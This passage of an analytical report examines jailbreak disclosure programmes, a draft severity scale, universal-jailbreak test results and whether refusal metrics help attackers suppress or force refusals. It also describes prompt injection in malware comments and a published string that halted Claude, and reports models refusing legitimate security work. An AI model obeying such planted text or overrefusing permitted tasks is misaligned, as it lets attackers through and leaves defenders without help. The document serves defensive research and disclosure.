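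DeLeeuw makes a similar distinction in the appendix on dual use. BioRefusalAudit found that Gemma 4 refused 65 of 75 prompts with its standard formatting and none without it. DeLeeuw published this openly because ordinary testing would reveal it. But if someone uses the tool to find a "novel exploitable mechanism", such as an internal feature that a person could suppress to switch off refusals, DeLeeuw recommends telling the developer before publishing.

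Whether a finding is new and exploitable matters more than whether ordinary testing can reveal it, because people also find jailbreaks by sending prompts and reading the replies. The formatting result is fairly easy to defend on those grounds. Companies that host a model usually add the formatting themselves, so the result mainly concerns people who run their own copy, who can already alter the model directly.

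Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of a flaw if it is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable, if malicious people could soon use it to do concrete harm, and if a specific fix is feasible. Only a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards meet these criteria, such as universal jailbreaks and failures involving biological or cyber attacks. Transluce classes most other problems with refusals as behavioural flaws.

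Most results from a refusal metric would be behavioural flaws by this standard. A table showing that a model declines too many harmless chemistry questions would help an attacker very little, but a set of phrasings that reliably gets hazardous biology answers from a hosted model probably meets all three criteria. The requirement for a feasible fix is harder to apply to open-weight models, since developers can't recall existing copies. A paper may well contain both kinds of result. The team can then publish the method at once and hold back the serious findings until the developer has had time to act.

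### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Coordinated disclosure works only if developers accept reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers often don't. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. They therefore know the disclosure system well, but mainly as people who send in reports.

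They found that, as of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities or have no such programme. SpaceXAI gives an email address for problems with its models. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Researchers may also worry about legal trouble, because testing for harmful answers can break a company's terms of use, and the usual promises not to take legal action against security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

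OpenAI and Anthropic take reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. Researchers must apply, and those accepted must sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", unless the company consents to disclosure. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In software security, researchers traditionally kept quiet for a few months while the company fixed the flaw, and could privately warn others affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the AI agreements don't clearly allow such warnings, even though one jailbreak may work on several companies' models.

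These terms would be especially awkward for a team that measures refusals. If the team submitted a weakness it found with its metric, it might lose the right to publish part of its results. But if it refused to sign, it might have no safe way to report the weakness.

Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and they have a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity because a serious one is embarrassing. Gleave has personal contacts at many of the companies, and still finds that they dispute how serious a problem is, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. Outsiders may also disagree that a problem is fixed. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a researcher's complaint that exactly the same prompts still jailbroke Claude after the company had marked the problem as resolved, and that the company did not answer his emails.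 This is one person's account, but an independent evaluator with the prompts could easily check whether they still work.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore reports because a written record of a risk could help someone sue them. Their evidence is indirect. They cite legal scholars who warned of this incentive in 2024, and OpenAI's support for a bill to limit developers' liability, though OpenAI later walked back that support. They acknowledge that understaffed safety teams would explain the silence just as well.

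Anthropic has a newer reporting channel that is much closer to what researchers want. Anyone can report a jailbreak that gets Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and can tell other affected developers. However, the programme doesn't pay them and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

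### Proposed reforms and Google's objection

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading rules and share data about jailbreaks with each other. They would keep confidentiality agreements. Full prompts and harmful replies would stay secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected companies sooner. Ideally, an independent expert would hear appeals about grading.

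For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house. It would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected developer at the same time and publish figures on how long fixes take. Researchers would get credit and payment, and no single company could suppress a finding indefinitely. The clearing house would need strong security because it would hold a valuable collection of working jailbreaks.

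Google disagrees that disclosure programmes are the right solution. It says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on the reporting tools built into its products. The point about long-term effort is reasonable for retraining, which can change how a model responds to many other requests. A report button also reaches many users who would never apply to a bug bounty.

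Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They also tried Google's two reporting tools. One lets a user mark a model's response as unsafe, but sends no acknowledgement. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, where Google warns that it may take no action. Neither has a place to describe the method used to get the response. This would also be a problem for anyone reporting a result from a refusal metric, which usually concerns a pattern across many prompts. Even if Google is right that fixes take a long time, it could accept detailed reports and acknowledge them.

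### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 showed how much can depend on a jailbreak's severity. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from identifying. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

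According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon took its report to administration officials on the evening of June 11, and at least five other companies also called officials. The next day, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1.

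The two sides disagreed about what the report showed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had been shown the report by Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. But a source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said it could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access.

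Anthropic's repair is also relevant to Google's argument about slow fixes. Within about two weeks of the controls, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate program that checks requests and replies, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A developer can therefore sometimes stop a particular jailbreak quickly, although the fix may increase over-refusal and leave the underlying model unchanged.

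### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

After the dispute, Anthropic began work on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies also planned a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, which Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
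|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level results that could do severe harm |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
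| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. For example, a jailbreak might produce output that would help even an expert hacker, but require rare skill with language models to reproduce. The capability gain is lower if only some of the results work and an attacker needs expertise to pick them out.

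The four scores add up to an initial level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers can raise the initial level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with another.

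The rule for scoring discoverability gives researchers a reason to contact the developer first. A technique scores zero while a trusted reporter keeps it secret and gets the full score once the reporter publishes it, even though the model hasn't changed. The rule also prevents developers from treating a jailbreak as less serious because it is already widely known.

#### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses a real software flaw to show how a jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools can do. Log4Shell was a serious vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used program for recording events in other software, and it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that could find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, which would be a substantial capability gain. If a jailbroken model did essentially the same thing today, the capability gain would be zero because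 every scanner already detects the flaw, so the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

This is a sensible way to decide which reports are urgent, but the scores depend heavily on who chooses the tools for comparison. If several companies' models had the same weakness, each company might compare its model with the others and score its own capability gain at zero, even though attackers could use the weakness in all of them. The draft doesn't clearly rule this out, so independent grading would be valuable even with a common scale.

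Anthropic also has a stake in how the scale works. In Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's technique offered little or no capability gain, so the report that led to Fable 5's withdrawal might well have been rated CJS-0. The draft may be right about that case, but a government that distrusted Anthropic's tests would probably also distrust a score based on them.

The scale covers only cyberattacks, and rates jailbreaks rather than the metrics that someone might use to find them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it, but want similar standards for other catastrophic risks and mention SecureBio's BioTIER as a possible basis for grading rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has since proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes it as modelled on CVSS,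 the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which sound much like three of Anthropic's axes. An industry group's standard would reduce any one company's influence over the rules, but it would not make the grading independent of the industry.

### Sending one report to many developers

A researcher who compares refusals across a dozen models may find a weakness that several of them share. Filling in the forms to report it to each developer can take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The 12 reporting systems they studied asked for different information, used incompatible categories and had different rules about what could be shared.

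Their solution is FLARE-AI, an open-source website that produces a single report that can go to every organisation that needs it. Users answer at least six questions and up to about 30 more, depending on the problem, and the site then suggests developers, security bodies and databases that should receive the report. When it launched on July 1, 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration and could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. Users could download the report and send it to the others themselves.

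FLARE-AI grew out of about two years of earlier work. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025), Longpre and Appel called for legal protection for researchers and shared systems for handling their reports. The new FLARE-AI website provides part of such a system, but it can't protect a researcher from a lawsuit or make a company respond.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University could help with the response. Since 1988, it has received reports of software vulnerabilities, coordinated repairs among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that a FLARE-AI report can go into the centre's existing case system, where its experts and a team specialising in AI security review it. If the report warrants action, they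 arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability.

CERT/CC had handled jailbreaks before FLARE-AI existed. In April 2025, it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT Coordination Center, 2025), a note on techniques that worked against several companies' services. The software-security system can therefore accommodate such reports, but CERT/CC coordinates companies and doesn't repair their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise call FLARE-AI an early step that depends on developers choosing to take part.

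### What developers may redact from their own reports

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from July 2025, asks developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Developers can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They send the fuller versions to the EU's AI Office.

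California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish certain documents, but lets them redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. Companies also set their own policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists the scope and transparency of redactions among the recent changes to the company's safety policy.

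These rules give developers good grounds to withhold hazardous prompts, detailed replies and jailbreaks they haven't yet fixed. A company would find it harder to cite safety as a reason for removing its overall refusal rate, because an attacker could learn very little from it. The company could try to argue that the figure is commercially sensitive, since it might lose customers over a poor one. California's requirement to explain redactions would at least make that argument easier for outsiders to notice and challenge.

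## Does a published metric help anyone suppress refusals?

A refusal metric is dangerous to publish only if it gives attackers something they don't already have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) applies the same idea to whole models, defining harmful capability uplift as the advantage a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. For a metric, the baseline is the model's visible replies, a general-purpose judge model and the scoring tools that researchers have already published.

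Many tools for scoring a model's responses already exist. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means attacking a model to test it. Of these, 39 used a named classifier, 35 a judge model and 14 a list of refusal phrases, and some used more than one. Only five developed their own definition of harm. Most of these researchers borrowed a scoring tool although they could have designed one, and attackers can do the same.

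*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) uses this argument to justify publishing in a neighbouring field. It measures how people can influence the sources that AI search engines cite. Its authors argue that the measurements help defenders more because would-be manipulators can already buy or observe the know-how. They still withheld their templates for generating content, which would have saved manipulators work.

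*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that even attackers who have a model's exact weights can benefit from a company's faster hardware or supporting software. By the same reasoning, a published metric could save attackers some time even if it is easy to rebuild.

### Which metrics could guide an attacker

A score helps someone tune prompts only if it rates single prompts, takes little compute and contains information that the visible reply doesn't. Of the metrics described earlier, the log-odds of a refusal opening comes closest to meeting all three conditions, for someone who has the weights. Judge models don't meet the third, because they only label text that the attacker can already read.

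BioRefusalAudit's divergence score should contain extra information because it draws on the model's internal activity, but there is little evidence yet that it would help anyone suppress refusals. In a follow-up with 100 explicitly worded hazard prompts, the model refused 67. DeLeeuw's software flagged 39 of those refusals (58%) because features linked to hazards were still active. Flagging that many barely narrows the search for weak refusals, and DeLeeuw doesn't report whether the flagged refusals were easier to overcome than the others. The average score also varied little across four framings of the request, from 0.698 to 0.733.

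A more accurate judge might help an attacker more than this suggests. Wan and colleagues applied eight scoring tools to the same 1,040 replies, which came from an attack on two Llama models. The tools all agreed on 928 replies, but the 112 they disagreed on included 39 of the 48 that a human reader counted as successful attacks. The tools were therefore least reliable on the replies an attacker would most want to identify. OpenAI's moderation tool found only 13 of the 48 and wrongly flagged 45 others, so an attacker who relied on it would miss most of their successes.

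However, one of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies by hand. An attacker could do the same, or read only the replies that two free tools disagreed about. A better judge would mainly help with searches that produce too many replies to read, and even there an attacker could instead use general-purpose models, which keep improving.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A company that hosts a model can notice repeated attempts to suppress refusals. Anthropic, for example, blocks some requests to Claude Fable 5 as they arrive and later analyses patterns of misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a summary of tests by FAR.AI, describes a race in which attackers may find a vulnerable model, give up, or "make enough noise for security people to catch them".

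A metric could reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs, and so help them succeed before the company closes their account. If 12% of attempts succeed, an attacker needs about 8.3 on average, and raising the rate to 15% cuts that to 6.7, which makes little difference. But if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the same proportional improvement saves an average of 200 attempts, each of which might have led the company to close the account. A useful metric would therefore matter most against the best-defended models, but those are also the models for which attackers are least able to compute internal scores.

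An open-weight model offers the best conditions for tuning prompts with a metric, but people who have the weights seldom need to tune prompts. Wan and colleagues tested two Llama models, comparing an attack that only changes the prompt with one that alters the model's internal processing to suppress refusals. The second attack succeeded more often on every scoring tool, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Both models are old and small, but someone who can disable refusals directly has little reason to search for wording that avoids them.

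Access to a private copy of one model may help someone attack a hosted model. DeLeeuw cites earlier research in which jailbreaks developed on one family of models also worked on others. A person could therefore use internal scores to develop a jailbreak on a private copy, then try it on a hosted model, leaving the company few attempts to notice. This is probably the most plausible way for a published internal metric to weaken a hosted model's safeguards. But the scores would describe a different model, and they wouldn't cover the hosted service's separate classifiers or account monitoring.

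### What attackers can do without a better metric

*When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (March 2026) found that automated prompt improvement guided by a safety score consistently made replies more dangerous than baseline prompts did. The effect was largest on open-weight models but also appeared on proprietary ones. This is good evidence that a score can be part of an effective attack, but much weaker evidence against publishing a new metric, because an attacker could use an existing score instead.

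Using ordinary scoring, FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's summary. The jailbreaks combined "simple, publicly available techniques". *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full technical report by Timm, Struppek and colleagues including Gleave (2026), counts a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one or more of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

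| Model (July 2026) | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 combinations chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The team also adapted public techniques and added a few of its own, so a beginner would pay more. FAR.AI also overstates one result in its summary, where it describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every area. The technical report lists no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

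For the two weaker models, a better refusal metric would have given an attacker almost no extra help. The team labelled replies with GPT-5.4-mini, a small general-purpose model, which missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified in a validation sample. Even so, in one case a random search found a universal jailbreak for less than the price of a video game. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was even easier to attack. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked on it without changes, so the attacker had nothing to tune.

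Experience made far more difference than scoring could have. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those chosen by one experienced tester. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The team also estimated that using the same judge to check each candidate briefly before testing it thoroughly cut costs by a factor of about 5 to 11 wherever random search had found a jailbreak. Someone defending restrictions could argue that a good metric might let novices acquire some of the tester's experience faster, but nobody seems to have tested this.

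The judge's errors may have mattered more in biology, where it missed a third of the successes in the validation sample. If it missed them at the same rate throughout, a jailbreak that always worked would appear to work only 67% of the time, below the 75% threshold. Random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the four models, but it might have found some with a better judge. These errors matter more to evaluators who want an accurate count than to an attacker, who needs only one method that works and can read its results.

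The test is less conclusive about the two stronger models because Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which a score showing partial progress would help most. Such models can be jailbroken, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A more accurate judge would probably not have changed the two models' results. When people checked 200 randomly chosen replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same companies, they found no successful jailbreaks.

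The case for caution is therefore limited to skilled attackers, well-defended models and metrics that show an attacker's progress before the model's reply changes. At least in July 2026, attackers who only wanted help from any frontier model could choose one with weaker safeguards. A metric would matter more if every company's safeguards became as strong as the best.

### A refusal metric on the jailbreak severity scale

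Anthropic's draft severity scale might be a natural way to rate this risk. One hypothetical case is a public program that estimates how close an open-weight model came to answering each of a set of requests about cyberattacks.

| Axis | Rating for the metric alone | Problem with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | The program produces no attack, so any harm comes through jailbreaks that people find with it |
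| Breadth | High, if it works for many kinds of request | Measuring many kinds of attack is different from enabling them |
| Ease of weaponization | No meaningful rating | Scoring starts once the attacker has a jailbreak, but a metric helps before then |
| Discoverability | Full marks, because it is public | A harmless list of refusal phrases would get the same rating |

With no capability gain, the program would be rated CJS-0, the lowest level under Anthropic's rules. That seems right for most refusal metrics, but a metric that led novices directly to a severe jailbreak would get the same rating unless reviewers raised it.

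It would make more sense to rate the jailbreaks that people could find with the metric, and then ask how the ratings would differ without it. The metric might make a particular jailbreak easier to find, which would raise its discoverability score, but it wouldn't change what the jailbreak can do. To estimate any increase in the score, someone would have to compare people who have the metric with people who don't.

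### An experiment to isolate the metric's effect

No published study appears to have compared how different scoring tools affect an attacker's search. Wan and colleagues come closest, because they scored the same replies with different tools. But they did so after the attacks were over, so their results show only how scoring affects the reported success rate. Timm and colleagues used the same judge for every search.

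An uplift study could test whether a published metric helps people suppress refusals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes uplift studies as controlled trials that compare a group with access to a model and a group without it. Here, every tester would have the model, and a random half would also have the published metric. Both groups would need the tools a real attacker would have, including a general-purpose judge model and an AI coding assistant. Otherwise, the experiment would measure the benefit of having any score at all.

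The developer would authorise the testing and provide an isolated copy of the model. To limit the danger, the testers could use requests that the developer has trained the model to refuse but whose answers are harmless. People who didn't know which group a reply came from would judge whether it was a success. The study shouldn't use the metric to judge this, because testers who had tuned their prompts against it would also have learned to exploit its mistakes. The study should report hosted and open-weight models separately and, for hosted models, record how many attempts the company's monitoring detected.

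If the metric made no difference, the researchers would need to know whether their experiment could have detected an effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that nobody can weigh a null result without a positive control, a case where the right answer is already known. The control here could be a third group that receives advice from an experienced tester instead of the metric. FAR.AI's results suggest that such advice should help a great deal on a weakly defended model, so if it didn't, something would be wrong with the experiment.

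#### How many attempts it would take

Suppose that testers with the metric succeed in 15 of 100 attempts, and testers without it succeed in 12 of 100. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed 3 points, from about −6 to +12. The result would be compatible with a metric that doubled the success rate, one that did nothing and one that wasted the testers' time.

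To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,030

attempts. If groups of 2,000 then had success rates of 15% and 12%, the interval would run from about 0.9 to 5.1 points, which would at least rule out a metric that did nothing.

Even 2,000 attempts per group may be too few, because the formula treats attempts as independent and a good tester tends to succeed repeatedly. If each group has 20 testers who make 100 attempts each, and the correlation between attempts by the same person is 0.05, the 2,000 attempts contain about as much information as 336 independent ones. More testers making fewer attempts each would help, but skilled testers are expensive. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* suggests that models without safety training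 can serve as cheap but imperfect substitutes for non-expert people. Such models could make thousands of attempts, although they might use a metric differently from a person.

The researchers should also decide beforehand how large an effect would justify restricting the metric. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises a framework that refers to "material uplift" without defining it, and the results of this experiment could be disputed for the same reason. A rise from 12% to 15% might be statistically clear but save an attacker only one or two attempts. Larger effects are more worrying and much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 12% to 22% would take only about 220 independent attempts per group, so a modest pilot study could show whether a metric gives attackers substantial help.

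## Can published material help someone force refusals?

People who induce refusals usually want to stop a model from working for somebody else, while people who suppress them usually want an answer to their own request. To induce a refusal for somebody else, they have to get their text into that person's prompt. They can often do this by placing it in a web page, file or message that the model will later read, which security researchers call prompt injection. The text only has to make the model, or a filter around it, treat an ordinary task as forbidden, so it can work without making the model do anything harmful.

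### What an induced refusal can disrupt

In a chat, a user may need only a minute to reword a request that was refused unnecessarily. A refusal can do far more harm when a model is handling one step of an automated process that nobody is watching. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can't help with that*, a newsletter from Cisco's security research group Talos, warns that refusals can slow or halt automated security investigations. The software can pass the case to a person, but that takes time, and the attacker may finish before anyone looks.

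In July 2026, a refusal that nobody had planned delayed the response to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, the company's main hosted model refused to help investigate, and staff lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions. Most organisations would probably have been slower than Hugging Face, since hosting open-weight models is its business.

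Models often refuse security work even when nobody has tampered with the prompt. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, studied requests from people defending computer systems. Models refused 34.3% of the requests about analysing malware but none of those about analysing logs, which contain little language that sounds like an attack. Someone who wants a scanner to refuse a malicious file may therefore need to add very little to it.

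In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026), researchers halted robots by feeding safety alerts of one to five tokens into their audio channel. The harm is similar to that of a forced refusal, because work stops when a model reacts cautiously to a false warning. But the halts weren't quite refusals, and they also happened with models that had no safety training.

### Anthropic's test string

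The clearest case of people using published test material against a model involves a string of characters in Anthropic's documentation that made Claude refuse on demand. Anthropic published it so that programmers who build on Claude could test whether their software can handle replies that a classifier cuts off. Such a reply may end partway with no explanation, and later requests will also fail unless the software removes or changes the refused turn. Without the string, programmers would have to write something that broke Anthropic's policies to run this test.

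The string could also work when someone other than the programmer supplied it. Aphyr, a blogger annoyed by spam from language models, added it to every page of a personal website so that Claude would end any conversation in which it read one of those pages. This did not always work, because Claude often read stored copies of pages and ignored the string in some kinds of formatting. One reader asked whether the string would also stop Claude from working on their code. Another complained that publicising the trick would lead someone to build a tool to defeat it, and Aphyr replied that anyone who wanted the string kept secret should ask Anthropic to remove it from the documentation.

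It is debatable whether Aphyr misused the string. Website owners have a reasonable interest in deciding which programs read their pages, and the string mainly affected people who asked Claude about those pages. Other uses would be harder to defend. Nick Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that someone could use the string to halt a program that relies on Claude to review code or sort support tickets. If the program stored the conversation and resent it with each request, one copy of the string could keep causing refusals until someone removed it. A user could also put the string in their own messages to stop an automated compliance check from reading them. Frichette links to a report of malware that used the technique.

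The string gave these people a dependable way to force refusals, which they didn't have before. They could have tried text about a forbidden subject, but Claude might have recognised that it was irrelevant and carried on. The string also contained nothing offensive that a filter would catch. Frichette calls the problem a risk in how programmers connect Claude to untrusted text, not a vulnerability in Claude itself. That puts too much of the responsibility on programmers, because Anthropic could fix the problem for everyone at once. By May 2026 it had done so, and the string no longer worked.

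#### A safer test feature

A company can let programmers trigger refusals for testing without letting everyone who writes a web page do the same. The simplest way is to make the trigger a separate setting in the request, outside the text the model reads. The programmer's software controls that setting, and a document can't change it. A reader of Aphyr's blog predicted that Anthropic would do something like this.

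The company could also make the setting work only with test accounts, so that a mistake in a programmer's code couldn't interrupt a live service. Or it could provide sample refusals for programmers to replay on their own computers. This would be easy and safe, but it wouldn't test the connection to the company's servers.

Anthropic's mistake was to give every customer the same trigger string and publish it in the documentation. If the trigger has to be part of the text, each customer could receive a different random string and replace it whenever it leaked, like the changeable key Kerckhoffs wanted for ciphers. The company could then document how the feature works without telling an outsider how to set it off.

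### Malware written to make scanners refuse

Security companies increasingly use language models to read suspicious files, and in 2026 some attackers tried to exploit the models' refusals. One attempt was part of Hades, a wave of malicious packages on PyPI, a public library of Python software. According to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*, Hades affected 37 installation files across 19 packages, and the security company Socket detected it on June 8. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* gives a different count in its title and lists legitimate bioinformatics tools among the infected packages.

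*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis of a malicious file that began with a long comment containing fake instructions and text on forbidden subjects. Computers skip comments when they run a program, but a language model may read them. According to the analysis, the comment could confuse a poorly designed AI scanner or make it refuse before it reached the malware. Conventional methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching how a program behaves, would still work.

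StepSecurity, another security company, described the comment as an instruction to report the package as clean. A model can't respond to both parts of the comment as intended, because a model that refuses can't also report the package as clean. But attackers don't know which scanner will read their file, and Zscaler points out that either response lets the malware through if the scanner treats a refusal as a pass.

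The second case came to light in August. The security company ESET found a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The group typically targets transport and energy, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. The script downloaded further malware, and one of its comments contained a decoy request for help with a weapon. ESET, which named this technique GuardBreaker, says the attackers hoped the request would make AI scanners refuse, but doesn't report that any did.

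Neither group seems to have needed a refusal metric, a published prompt set or any research on over-refusal. Most people who have used a chatbot know that it won't help build a weapon of mass destruction. The attackers also had no reason to disguise their text as harmless, because they wanted the model to notice it.

However, attackers do copy one another. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes malware from January 2025 with a comment that falsely told AI tools the file was harmless. Over the next 15 months, Cisco Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts, from at least four people or groups. The comment was meant to produce a false verdict rather than a refusal, but ready-made text that causes refusals could spread in the same way.

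### How often planted text works

Cisco Talos studied 84 malware samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure covers every kind of attempt to mislead AI analysis, including false claims that a file is safe, so it isn't a refusal rate.

A few experiments have measured refusals separately. In *Acoda* (2026), researchers planted alarming text in ten code samples and had two small models analyse each one three times. Each model refused at least once, but in fewer than half of its 30 replies. The text also told the models not to analyse the code, so some refusals may have come from obedience rather than caution.

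In an older paper, *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (first released in 2024), Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) searched for short pieces of text that would make a safeguard reject harmless requests. Their main target was Llama Guard 3, a separate model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe.

| Test | Target | What the attacker had | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | The target's weights | Over 97% at best |
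| Zhang and colleagues | Llama Guard 2 | Text developed on Llama Guard 3 | 65.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Ordinary queries | Under 16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Text developed on Llama Guard 3 | 0.7% |
| *Acoda* | Two small code models | A fixed block of planted text | Under 50% |

The results vary too widely for a single figure to describe how well induced refusals work. Success depended heavily on whether the attacker had the safeguard's weights, and text that worked on one model often failed on an unrelated one. None of the targets is a leading model of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current scanners.

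#### What a metric adds to the search

Zhang and colleagues also provide a rough test of how much a detailed score helps. When they had the weights, they guided their search by the probability that the safeguard would reject a request, which is close to the log-odds score. When they could only send queries, they counted rejections. On Llama Guard 3, counting rejections succeeded 18% less often on average, although it found shorter text.

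This comparison favors the simpler method, because its search used words that had often appeared in the earlier search, which used the weights. The weights also let Zhang and colleagues calculate which changes were most promising, so the difference between the methods doesn't show the effect of the score alone. Still, an ordinary refusal rate was enough to guide a fairly successful search.

In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a published refusal metric to find prompts that models refuse. Their program repeatedly reworded harmless requests and mostly kept the versions with the highest scores. Each score combined a public classifier's estimate that the reply was a refusal with the tested model's confidence in its reply. The resulting test set has 582 prompts, and its average refusal rate across nine models was 85% higher than the next-best benchmark's.

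This shows that a metric can guide a search for refusals as well as for ways around them. Wu and colleagues wanted to find and reduce over-refusal, but someone with worse motives could run the same kind of search. That person would need the model's weights, a requirement Wu and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. The published classifier was convenient but easy to replace.

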